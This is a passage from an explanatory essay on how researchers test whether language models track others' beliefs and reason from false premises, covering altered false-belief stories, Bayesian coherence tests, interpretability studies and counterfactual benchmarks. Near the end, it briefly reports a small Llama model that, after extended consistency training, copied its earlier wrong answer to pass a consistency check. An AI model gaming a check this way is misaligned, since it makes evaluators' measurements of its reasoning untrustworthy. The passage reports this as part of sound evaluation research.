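Running the old test would not be enough either, because Ullman's stories have been online since February 2023 and later models may have trained on them. Ullman foresaw this and declined to publish a systematic set of variations, adding in a footnote that the paper was already "likely shooting future researchers in the foot". Besides memorising the stories, a model could learn from published examples that a transparent container means the character knows the contents, and this shortcut would let it pass every story of Ullman's type.

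A further alteration could reveal whether a model is using the new shortcut. The bag could be transparent but in a dark room, with a Braille label that Sam reads with her fingers. The shortcut gives "popcorn", while someone who thinks about what Sam can perceive will say "chocolate". Researchers can keep adding such twists, but each one makes the story longer and requires more knowledge unrelated to belief, so people would need to take the same test. The altered stories also need checking. When *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to reword moral dilemmas without changing the underlying conflict, two reviewers read 100 of the results. They agreed that all of them kept the conflict, but 6% failed at least one other check, such as whether the text still read naturally.

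Passing an altered story rules out only the shortcuts that would have given a different answer. Passing many kinds of alteration is therefore much stronger evidence that a model infers beliefs than passing many stories of one type, especially if the alterations change the right answer back and forth. If a model fails an altered story but demonstrably has the other knowledge the story requires, the failure shows that its correct answer to the original did not depend on the fact that made it correct. For example, the bag's opacity was not the reason GPT-3.5 said "chocolate" in the original story. Such a failure does not show that the model never tracks beliefs. GPT-4 failed every story with a transparent box, but it usually changed its answer when somebody told the character the truth.

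## Does one model of other people lie behind a system's answers?

A language model that passed many kinds of altered story would probably be inferring what each character believes, but it might not be using one set of ideas about how people think. Someone who expects John to look in the box, because he thinks the book is there, can also work back from his actions to his beliefs and desires. If John walks straight to the basket, she will conclude that he has found out about the move, or that he wants something else. Her prediction and her explanation both rest on the same ideas about how beliefs and desires lead to action. A language model could give both answers without relying on shared ideas, if it had learned separately how people tend to answer each kind of question.

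### Forwards and backwards

Psychologists who describe theory of mind as a theory usually mean a causal model that can both predict a person's actions from their beliefs and desires and infer their beliefs and desires from their actions. If one causal model produces both kinds of answer, Bayes' rule determines how the predictions and inferences must be related.

Suppose Maya believes that a box holds apples and a basket holds oranges. (The figures in this example are invented.) A language model gives a probability of 0.9 that she will choose the box if she likes apples, and 0.2 if she doesn't. Before she moves, the two possibilities are equally likely. If she then chooses the box,

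P(likes apples | box) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

If we ask the model directly how likely it is that Maya likes apples, given that she chose the box, it should answer about 0.82. An answer of 0.4 would be incoherent regardless of what people would answer, because it would treat her choice as evidence against liking apples, although the model's own predictions make that choice 4.5 times as likely if she likes them.

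A very odd theory of mind can pass this test. A model might predict that people avoid the fruit they like, giving Maya a 0.2 probability of choosing the box if she likes apples and 0.9 if she doesn't. If she chooses the box, the model should then infer a probability of only 0.18 that she likes apples. Such a model would fail every comparison with people, but its answers would be coherent. The test therefore doesn't require a behaviour match or a computation match.

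It does require a prior, the probability of each possibility before the action. The answer of 0.4 would be coherent if the model's prior probability that a person likes apples were only 13%. A tester must therefore measure the model's prior or state one in the story.

### Fruit and films

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind using two small imaginary worlds. In ContainerWorld, a character stands next to a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character cannot see inside but has beliefs about the contents, and likes at least one of the fruits. The 9 possible pairs of contents, 9 pairs of beliefs and 3 sets of desires make 243 combinations. For each one, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container the character would open and read the probabilities it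 assigned to the words "box" and "basket".

MovieWorld has the same logical structure. A character at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, so waiting takes the place of walking. Each film is an action film, a romance or a mixture, and the character has beliefs about the genres and likes at least one of them. Every combination in one world has a counterpart in the other, so a system that applies a general theory of how people choose should give similar answers in both.

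The first study compared GPT-4o's predictions with a simple rule-based model of human reasoning, and with weakened versions that ignored beliefs, desires or costs. In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o's predictions matched the full model best. This result is less impressive because the full model chooses the box 85% of the time, and sends the character across the room to the basket only when the box holds nothing but a disliked fruit. A weakened version that always chose the box therefore matched GPT-4o fairly well too. But the full model matched better, so GPT-4o must sometimes have sent the character to the basket for the right reason.

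The second study repeated this in MovieWorld. The full model again matched GPT-4o's answers best, though less closely than before, and a version that ignored beliefs came second. The researchers also reversed the questions in both worlds, telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking for the character's beliefs, desires or both. They then correlated its answers in one world with the matching answers in the other.

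For the third study, they used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should have inferred from each action, given its own predictions, and compared this with what it did infer. They call agreement between the two "consistency" and use "coherence" for the first study. Because a system might infer beliefs and desires from actions without following Bayes' rule, they added a looser check, called validity. An inference is valid if GPT-4o, given the inferred beliefs and desires in the prediction task, predicts the action that the character took. For example, if GPT-4o infers from Maya's choice of the box that she likes apples, then when it is told that she likes apples, it must predict that she will choose the box.

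The table combines the correlations between worlds with the MovieWorld figures from *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same work.

| What GPT-4o had to give | Correlation between the two worlds | Correlation with the answer Bayes' rule requires (MovieWorld) | Valid inferences (MovieWorld) |
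|---|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 | – | – |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.03 | 81.1% |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.57 | 83.5% |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.13 | 88.9% |

In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o's inferences did not correlate positively with the answers given by Bayes' rule. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions and inferences are unrelated, and that its social skill does not come from a theory of mind.

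### What the looser measure shows

The validity figures seem to fit that conclusion badly. The 2026 version treats them as a failure because they fall short of 100%, but neither version gives the chance score or the best score a coherent system could get. One can calculate both from the design, assuming every combination counted towards the score.

The researchers asked for an inference after each of the two possible actions. A system that ignored the action would give the same inference both times. That inference would lead to only one of the actions, so the system would score exactly 50%. GPT-4o scored much higher, at 81% to 89%.

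The best possible score can also be below 100%. If a character believes that both containers hold only apples, the full human model always predicts that he will walk to the nearer one. No desire would explain a walk to the farther one, but the test includes that case. Across all combinations, a system that followed the human model perfectly could give a valid inference at most 72% of the time for desires and 83% for beliefs. It could reach 100% only on the joint task, where it can choose both the desire and the belief. GPT-4o's limits are different because its predictions differ from the human model's, but they may well be below 100% too.

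GPT-4o's inferences therefore depend on the action, usually in a way that is consistent with its predictions. This is still weak evidence for a causal model, because associating people with things they like would produce many valid inferences in both directions without any representation of how beliefs and desires combine.

In the table, GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs were the most alike across the two worlds, but they were almost unrelated to its predictions. This may be because the prompts state what each container really holds or what each film really is. If GPT-4o tended to assume that characters believe the truth, its answers would match across worlds and hardly depend on the action.

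That assumption is reasonable, since people are usually right about such things. But the formulas in the 2025 version give every possible belief the same prior, whatever the containers hold. A system with a sensible prior could therefore use Bayes' rule perfectly and still score badly. To rule this out, the researchers would have to ask GPT-4o what the character believes before any action takes place, and use that answer as the prior.

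### Problems with the questions

A system with a single theory of choice could also reasonably give different probabilities in the two worlds, because fifty steps and an 85-minute wait are not equally unpleasant. In the 2025 prompts, the ContainerWorld question is which container John "would" take fruit from, while the MovieWorld question is which screening Alex "should" go to, which sounds like a request for advice. Good advice depends on what the films really are, and the prompt includes that information. This could help explain why a model that left out Alex's beliefs came second in MovieWorld.

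A smaller problem is that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "dislikes" into "dis" and "likes", and Muchovej and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates the probability of words made up of several tokens. They doubt that this matters, since it applies to every task. But "likes" and "dislikes" are answers only to questions about desires, so the error could distort those inferences without affecting the predictions. The error is probably small, because in a fixed answer format hardly anything except "likes" can follow "dis", so the probability of the first token is close to that of the whole word.

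The order of the answers may matter more. GPT-4o had to fill in a form that put the character's attitude to apples before the attitude to oranges, so its probabilities for oranges depend on what it had just written about apples. Suppose it considers only two cases possible, that John likes only apples or only oranges, and gives them equal probability. Once it has written that he likes apples, it will give a probability near 1 to his disliking oranges, and a single reading will miss the case in which he likes only oranges. It would be better to ask for the probability of each complete combination.

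### How coherent are people?

Muchovej and colleagues expected a system with a theory of mind to score at or near the maximum, but they did not give the questions to people. They had some reason for their expectation, because in 2017 Chris Baker and colleagues found that people's inferences from other people's actions closely followed Bayes' rule in a simple setting. But that study used different questions and doesn't show how people would do with hundreds of separate prompts about fruit.

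*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) illustrates what a human baseline would look like. It reanalyses the answers of 294 people who had read about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The participants estimated the chance that each was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that one of them had performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. The paper compares each person's second estimate with the one that Bayes' rule gives from that person's other answers. People came close to it, as did GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which each completed the task 420 times.

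But the order of the questions changed the answers. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (no overlap between the answers from the two orders), the effect was 0.33 for people, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude. When Claude first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, it was 100% certain who the doctor was in all 210 sessions. When it made those estimates last, its median answer about who the doctor was fell to 95%. People were not perfectly coherent either, so a fair test would measure whether a model is less coherent than they are.

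The hospital task was also easier in one respect, because people and models answered all the questions in one session and could keep their answers consistent. Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question separately. This test is stricter, and fair if GPT-4o has a stable theory of mind, but people rarely face anything like it.

### Newer models

Muchovej and colleagues collected GPT-4o's answers in November 2024, using the version released that May. They expected other models to perform similarly but allowed that larger ones might develop a theory of mind. No one seems to have published a repeat of their test on a newer model. One obstacle is that the method needs token probabilities, which companies often withhold.

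Research on belief updating in general suggests what to expect. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how closely changes in a model's probabilities after new evidence correlated with the changes Bayes' rule required. In five families of open models, the correlation was higher in larger models and those with better scores on standard benchmarks.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a much sharper difference between models that reason before answering and models that don't. In one test, models had to identify a fictional protein from a series of measurements. The proteins' properties were randomly generated, so no answer could come from the training data. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten measurements.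 With access to code, they also closely approximated probabilities that have no exact formula.

A current reasoning model could therefore almost certainly do the sum about Maya, but this wouldn't show that it has a theory of mind, because the text supplies the 0.9 and the 0.2. In Muchovej and colleagues' test, the model must get such numbers from its own expectations about people and use the same ones when it reasons backwards. A reasoning model might do this by writing out what the character would do under each set of desires. If those predictions matched the ones it gave in separate conversations, it would pass the coherence test by an explicit method, as a careful person might.

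Filbry and colleagues also distinguish between coherence within one conversation and coherence across several. They test both by looking for sets of bets that would lose money whatever happened. For example, if a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, betting at those probabilities would mean paying 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. Agreement across conversations is better evidence that both answers have a common source, because the model can't refer to its first answer and adjust the second to fit, as it can within one conversation.

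### One set of machinery for several tasks?

With behavioural tests, researchers can only infer a common source for a model's answers from the pattern of those answers. They can look for it more directly in open models, whose internal activity they can record and change. If a model has one representation of other people's minds, it should use that representation in more than one kind of task.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Emergent Social World Models* with theory of mind and pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Their functional integration hypothesis is that models use much of the same machinery for both, rather than separate machinery for each.

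The study began with the scores of 48 open models, none larger than 72 billion parameters, on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.68). This alone is weak evidence of a shared ability, because better models do better at most things. But a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its scores on two general language tests did.

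Next they looked for the machinery in 20 of the models, with a method from brain research. Neuroscientists find the regions involved in theory of mind by comparing brain activity during two kinds of story. In one kind, a person has a false belief. In the other, something like a photograph or a printed timetable is out of date. Both stories contain outdated information, but only the first requires a reader to think about a mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the same contrast, along with others based on irony and deception, economic games and moral decisions. GPT-5 wrote 1,400 new stories for the purpose. The rest of the procedure was as follows:

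1. Record the activity of every unit in the model just before it answers each story.
2. Select the units whose activity differs most between stories that require theory of mind and stories that don't, up to 1% of all units.
3. Set the activity of those units to zero and test the model again.
4. Do the same with an equal number of units that showed the least difference, as a control.

Disabling the selected units made the models worse at both theory of mind and pragmatics, and more so than the control did. Scores on the general language tests did not clearly fall. These results fit the hypothesis, but the differences from the control were small. The estimated effect on theory of mind was 0.25 in log odds compared with the intact model, but only 0.06 compared with the control. For a model that starts at 70% accuracy, an effect of 0.25 is a loss of five to six percentage points. Only about one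 of those points is specific to the selected units, and the rest apparently came from disabling units at all.

Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and several results support that caution. They predicted more damage to pragmatics than to general language ability, but the data did not clearly show this. The advantage over the control appeared mainly for units selected with stories about false beliefs or economic games. It did not appear for units selected with stories about irony and deception, which they find puzzling because those stories are the closest to pragmatics. They also note that switching off whole groups of units is a coarse method, and that the result depends on whether the datasets measure theory of mind and pragmatics.

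In 13 of the models, the researchers also tested entity tracking, in which a model reads what is in each of several boxes and has to report the contents of one. The task involves no character's beliefs, yet disabling the selected units harmed performance on it about as much as on theory of mind and pragmatics, and often more. The shared mechanism may therefore partly be a general ability to keep track of what is where, which John's story also requires but which isn't a theory of mind.

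### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced a belief through a model step by step. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and found similar mechanisms in a smaller and a larger model. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model seems to proceed as follows:

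1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It stores the labels of the character and the container together with the drink they belong to.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their labels to find the matching drink and retrieves that drink's label, "second".
4. It uses the label "second" to retrieve the word "coffee".

The researchers call each retrieval a lookback, because the model returns to information it stored earlier. Their best evidence comes from an experiment with two stories. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the internal activity at the end of this story's prompt into the model as it processed the original story. Copying it from the late layers changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so the activity there contained the word itself. Copying it from the middle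 layers changed the answer to "beer".

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both questions, but it makes sense if the model's middle layers represent "the first drink", which is tea in one story and beer in the other. Learning only which words tend to go with Carla and cups would not explain this answer. The researchers derived the prediction from the proposed mechanism before running the test, which makes the result more convincing than if they had come up with the explanation afterwards.

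When a sentence says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model creates another label for that sentence and later uses it to retrieve information about Carla. Its answer about what Bob believes is in her cup then changes from unknown to "coffee". The answer changed in the same way when the researchers copied in the model's activity at such a sentence from another story, although the text still said that Bob could not see her.

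This, like the Othello experiments, is good evidence of functional grounding in a narrow sense. The model has internal states that track who did what and who saw it, and its answers depend on them. The mechanism also works for different names and drinks, so it does not depend on a memorised story. But Prakash and colleagues studied only 80 examples that the model had already answered correctly. The text states outright who can observe whom, and the instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" if a character is unaware of something. In John's story, by contrast, the reader has to work out that he could not see the move because he had left the room. GPT-4 missed this kind of step in the stories about transparent bags.

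### Stated and inferred beliefs

Steele and colleagues' experiments help to connect what a character saw with the model's answer about what she believes. Besides the part of the model's activity that selects belief or reality, they found another part that holds the colour itself. The model uses this part both when the text states a belief ("Anna believes the cup is blue") and when the belief must be inferred from what the character saw. In base models, changes the researchers had learned to make using one kind of belief had 74% to 97% of their usual effect on the other.

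A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached its answers about inferred and stated beliefs in different ways. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter the character saw, the model changed its answer about her inferred belief in 99% of cases. When the text stated her belief, adding a sentence about what she saw did not change the answer, so the model wasn't simply reacting to any mention of seeing.

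They also removed the part that selects belief or reality from an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Correct answers about beliefs fell from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. This effect is much larger and more specific than the one Tsvilodub and colleagues found, although the stories are also much simpler and more uniform.

Other work suggests that such states can be fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers could read a character's belief from the activity of two models with about 7 billion parameters, and change the models' answers on other tasks by altering that activity. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the representation of the real situation stayed fairly stable, but the representation of other people's beliefs shifted, even when the rewording should have made no difference. This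 would explain why a model might answer one version of a story correctly and fail another.

### What internal evidence can add

Changing a model's internal state can settle whether, for a particular set of stories, the model used the character's perspective or a cue that happened to accompany it, because the answer should change only if the model was using that state. These experiments can also show why a model fails. For example, the model may never represent what the character saw, or it may represent it without using it.

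With this method, a flexible enough search can find a pattern that changes the answer when researchers manipulate it, even though the model doesn't normally use it. This is why Steele and colleagues also removed the part they had found and checked that the model's ordinary answers got worse. Researchers also need access to a model's internals, so outsiders can study open models but not most of the strongest commercial ones. And no experiment on units or layers can decide whether a mechanism for looking up who saw what counts as "theory of mind", because that depends on what one thinks the term requires.

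If human-like reasoning about other people requires a causal model that runs in both directions, from mental states to actions and back, the evidence from inside language models so far covers only part of it. Prakash and colleagues and Steele and colleagues studied how a language model gets from what a character did or saw to what the character believes. Steele and colleagues state that they did not test whether the language model predicts actions from beliefs, and neither group tested whether it can infer a desire from a choice.

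An experiment could combine their methods with Muchovej and colleagues' questions. Researchers would first find the internal state that represents Maya's liking for apples when a language model predicts which container she will choose. They would then look for the same state when the language model is given her choice and must infer what she likes. If the language model uses one causal model for both answers, her choice should activate that state, and changing the state should change the inferred desire. If changing the state affects only the predictions, the language model has probably learned the two tasks separately.

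## Can models reason from a premise that is false?

To predict where John will look for his book, a reader has to reason from his belief that it is in the box, although the story has made that belief false. Counterfactuals require a similar skill, but no character has to believe the false premise. If language models only imitate text, their answers to counterfactual questions should tend to revert to what is true in the real world, because that is what people usually write about.

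### Vegetarian cats

In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) looked for this pull by comparing the probabilities of two rival endings. One item reads "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", followed by either "fish" or "cabbages". A model should prefer "cabbages" if it reasons from the premise and "fish" if it relies on what people usually write about cats.

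A model might make "cabbages" more probable after any mention of vegetarians, simply because the two words often appear in the same texts. To test for this, Li and colleagues wrote a version that keeps the first sentence but continues "In reality, families feed cats with". The text still mentions vegetarians, but the right answer is now "fish".

The table shows how often each model preferred "cabbages", or the matching word in other items, in a large set of computer-generated examples.

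| Model | No premise (right answer: fish) | Counterfactual premise (right answer: cabbages) | Same premise, then "In reality" (right answer: fish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 35.2% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 47.2% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 36.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3 | 14.7% | 71.3% | 28.0% |

"In reality" made little difference to four of the five models, so their preference for "cabbages" seems to have come mostly from the word "vegetarians". GPT-3's preference fell by 43 points to 28.0%, but that is nearly twice its rate with no premise, so the associated word still had some effect. On items taken from an experiment with people, GPT-3's rate fell much less, from 68.8% to 56.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that the generated items were easier because "vegetarians" was further from the end of the text.

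GPT-3 could still have passed the "In reality" version by using the fact that cats eat fish, so the researchers replaced the cats with unspecified pets. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so the better ending for "In fact, people feed the pets with" is "fish". After "Because the pets are vegetarians", the better ending is "cabbages". In the generated items, GPT-3 preferred "fish" 47.6% of the time after "if" and 32.2% after "because", so it did respond to the grammar of the counterfactual. But it preferred "fish" 73.8% of the time when the text didn't mention vegetarians. The word "vegetarians" therefore moved GPT-3 away from the correct ending after "if" by more than the counterfactual grammar moved it back.

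In all five models, the more strongly a model favoured the true ending without a premise, the more strongly it tended to favour the counterfactual ending when given a counterfactual premise. This does not fit the idea that knowing a fact makes it harder for a model to follow a premise that contradicts it. Li and colleagues offer an explanation that involves no reasoning. People probably write more counterfactuals about the facts they mention often, so a model may have seen more examples to copy.

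### The three steps of a counterfactual

The cat item requires only one piece of knowledge about vegetarians. A counterfactual about a particular event usually requires more, because everything that the change doesn't affect has to stay as it was. Suppose a plant's growth in centimetres, *y*, depends on the litres of water it gets, *x*, and on everything else about it, *u*:

*y* = 2*x* + *u*.

One plant got 3 litres and grew 7 centimetres. To find out how much it would have grown with 5 litres, one proceeds as follows:

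1. **Infer the background.** Since 7 = 2 × 3 + *u*, this plant's *u* is 1. Perhaps its soil is slightly better than average.
2. **Change the premise.** Set *x* to 5 and leave *u* at 1.
3. **Work out the result.** The plant would have grown 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 centimetres.

Without the first step, we could predict only the average result for plants given 5 litres, which is 10 centimetres if *u* averages zero. That answer belongs to the second of Pearl's levels, while 11 belongs to the third. The same steps apply to John. His walk to the box shows that he wants the book, and that desire is part of the background. If we change the story so that he stays in the room but still wants the book, he walks to the basket.

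Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on problems of this kind. Each problem listed several pairs of *x* and *y* produced by one formula, without stating the formula. It then pointed to one pair, gave a new value of *x*, and asked what *y* would have been in that case. A model therefore had to estimate the multiplier from the examples as well as allow for the background. It did not need to calculate *u* explicitly, because the three steps reduce to

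new *y* = old *y* + multiplier × (new *x* − old *x*),

which for the plant is 7 + 2 × (5 − 3) = 11.

A 12-layer model of the GPT-2 type learned to solve new problems with nearly the smallest possible error. Three older kinds of network, which read a sequence one item at a time, also learned the task, but they were less accurate and needed more examples in each problem. When the researchers removed the GPT-2 model's attention mechanism, it did no better than guessing the average. This is unsurprising, because the answer depends on the right earlier pair, and only attention carries information from one position in the text to another. Spreading eight attention units over eight layers worked better than putting them all in one layer. Training on a greater variety of formulas also reduced the error, even on problems drawn from a different distribution.

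These results show that a system trained only to predict can learn to compute counterfactuals, including for numbers it has never seen. However, every training problem ended with the correct counterfactual answer. Records of real plants don't contain such answers, because nobody can observe how a plant would have grown with more water. The training data went beyond associations, so Miller and colleagues do not contradict Pearl's claim that associations alone are not enough. The nearest equivalent in ordinary text is what people write about how things would have turned out, which is less plentiful and often wrong.

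### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Another way to test reasoning from a false premise is to change one rule of a task that models do well. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks. In one, the model adds numbers in base nine, where each column carries over at nine instead of ten, so 45 + 37 is 83, not 82. In others, a programming language numbers list items from one instead of zero, or knights and bishops swap starting squares in chess. The researchers call these tasks counterfactual, but in a looser sense than Pearl's, because the model only has to work from a new rule and doesn't have to infer the background of a past event.

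A model might fail because it didn't understand the new rule, so the researchers added an easier question about each rule, which they call a counterfactual comprehension check. For base nine, they asked for the number that comes after a given number, such as 20 after 18.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude model and Google's PaLM 2 nearly always did worse under the changed rules. In arithmetic, their accuracy sometimes fell from almost perfect to almost zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the rules cannot explain most of its drop in accuracy. Neither asking the models to think step by step nor giving them 16 worked examples of addition eliminated the drop.

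Wu and colleagues conclude from their results that a model can both reason and recite memorised answers. All the models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in the other bases, as one would expect if it had memorised many ordinary sums. But the models mostly beat chance under the changed rules, and problems that were harder under the usual rules were generally harder under the new ones too.

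In one task, the models had to determine whether a conclusion followed from a set of statements, regardless of whether the statements were true. They were right more often when they took the premises to be true. They were also right more often when a conclusion that followed was true, or one that didn't follow was false. People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

Wu and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. They suppose people might also do worse in a hurry but would manage with enough time. They concede that some changes may make a task harder in itself. For example, someone who knows a tune in its usual key may have to recall it first and then transpose every note, which adds a step.

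### The scrambled alphabet

Researchers studying analogies have disagreed about what makes an altered task hard. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outscored university students on several kinds of analogy problem. One kind uses letter strings. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m".

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that such puzzles appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 might have learned them there. They randomly shuffled the alphabet into an order that begins "x y l k w b" and later contains "t n j r q a". In one puzzle, "x y l k" becomes "x y l b", and the task is to change "t n j r" in the same way. The last letter moves two places along the new alphabet, so the answer is "t n j a".

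GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of these puzzles in four of the six categories. It did well only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, which don't require finding a new letter in the alphabet. The 121 students who took the same test did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet. Hodel and West treat the students' scores only as a check that the puzzles were reasonable. They point out that adults would also outscore children, and nobody would infer from this that children cannot reason.

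In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) disrupted the alphabet to varying degrees, either by moving between 2 and 20 letters or by replacing letters with symbols. They tested 263 people and three models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed high while the models' fell sharply. On more complex puzzles, both people and models did poorly, whatever the alphabet.

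In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that the models' difficulty was with counting. Using a scrambled alphabet requires working out each letter's position in a list, and language models of that period were known to count badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code, which it mainly used to look up the positions, it did about as well as people (99 people took the one-place puzzles and 97 the two-place ones). Without code it did much worse. With code, it did equally well on a second scrambled alphabet, so it had probably not memorised the published one.

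Even GPT-4's mistakes looked fairly human. About 46% of its errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data. For example, when "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", the intended rule is to sort the letters by the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result.

This is the kind of argument about side demands that Millière and Rathkopf recommend, and an experiment supports it. But the experiment changed more than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first, which may explain some of the improvement. Human-level performance was also modest on these puzzles, since GPT-4 with code got 50 of 120 wrong.

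Some of Lewis and Mitchell's results are hard to explain by counting. The models were generally good at naming the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, which is most of what the simplest puzzles require. They also did much worse on number-grid puzzles, which have no scrambled alphabet, when the empty cell was not in the bottom right corner, while people were unaffected. But replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to the models, so they had not simply memorised sequences of numbers.

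GPT-4 probably could find and apply an abstract rule but relied on familiar materials and formats more than people do. None of these studies tested a reasoning model, which can work through an unfamiliar alphabet in writing, letter by letter, without running any code.

### Socks and televisions

Reasoning from a premise also involves noticing when it makes no difference. Consider two sentences:

- If Mark pulls the plug on his TV, then it will be turned off.
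- If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working.

Both sentences may have a high conditional probability, meaning that the second half is likely given the first. But the second sounds odd, because the TV would work just as well if Mark were barefoot. A system that had learned only which things tend to occur together might accept both.

Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, tested whether language models make this distinction. They used 144 conditional sentences from a 2016 experiment with people. In each sentence, the first half supports the second, counts against it or is unrelated to it. Versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 rated how acceptable or how probable each sentence was, from 0 to 100. In a separate task, they rated how probable the second half was, supposing the first was true. The researchers could then test whether a real connection between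 the halves raised a sentence's rating beyond what its conditional probability would predict.

Most of the models rated supporting conditionals higher than irrelevant ones when conditional probability was held constant, but not consistently. The difference was about 30 points for Qwen 2.5 72B but only 1 point for Llama 3.1 70B, whose ratings therefore depended almost entirely on conditional probability. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the 70B model's difference to 19 points. Without examples, the smaller Llama model distinguished the two kinds of sentence better than the larger one.

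People's average ratings were about 69 for supporting conditionals, 25 for irrelevant ones and 24 for those in which the first half counts against the second. The models also rated the last two kinds low, but when given no worked examples, only Qwen 2.5 72B came close to people on supporting conditionals, with an average of 66. People gave more weight to conditional probability when the two halves were connected than when they weren't, and some models did too, though less systematically. The human averages are rough because as few as three people rated some of the sentences.

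Orth and colleagues also found a reason for caution about the method that Li and colleagues used. They measured the probability that each model assigned to the words of the second half, given the context and the first half. This correlated only weakly (between 0.08 and 0.16) with the conditional probability that the same model gave when prompted for one. A measure that corrects for length correlated only slightly better. The probability of a sentence's wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability a model gives for the event it describes.

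### Changing a premise and changing it back

All these tests need a correct answer or a human rating. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a test that needs neither, called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, makes up a change to the question and answers the new version. It then undoes the change and answers a third time, and this last answer should match the first.

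In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Microsoft's model Phi-4 correctly answered that the shop sold 25 OLED sets. It then supposed that, because of a promotion, 5 more of the 40 were smart TVs, which left 20 OLED sets. When it dropped this assumption, it returned to 25, so it passed the test.

Phi-4 failed on a problem about a child's toys. Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. Phi-4 correctly calculated that the tube held 14 balls. It then changed the total to 70 and got 22, which is also right. But when it restored the total to 62, it also reduced the stuffed animals to 6, and got 16. It didn't keep the background fixed, which the second step of a counterfactual requires.

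The researchers tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen3 families on two sets of mathematics problems and one of short computer programs. On the easier mathematics problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent, while the reverse was generally true on the programs. Lin and colleagues take the first pattern as a sign that the models had memorised the well-known mathematics problems and could not reason about changes to them. That is plausible, but a model may also fail because it has to write its own changes and reversals, which solving the original problem doesn't require.

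Passing is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the test never checks the second answer. Lin and colleagues argue that the third answer depends on the second being correct, but Phi-4 could have said 18 instead of 20 for the televisions and still returned to 25 by solving the original problem again. It could also have copied its first answer, because all three answers appeared in one text. Lin and colleagues saw this copying in a small Llama model after they rewarded it for consistency for longer than they recommend. The model reasoned that the third answer should be a random number, then repeated its first answer, which was wrong. The researchers suggest asking the questions separately when such shortcuts are a concern.

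The method was more successful as an aid. When the researchers discarded inconsistent answers and let the model try again, accuracy rose for most models on mathematics problems with an added condition, but results for altered programs were mixed. No people took the test, so nobody knows how consistent a person would be when inventing and undoing the changes.

### What frontier models do with open questions

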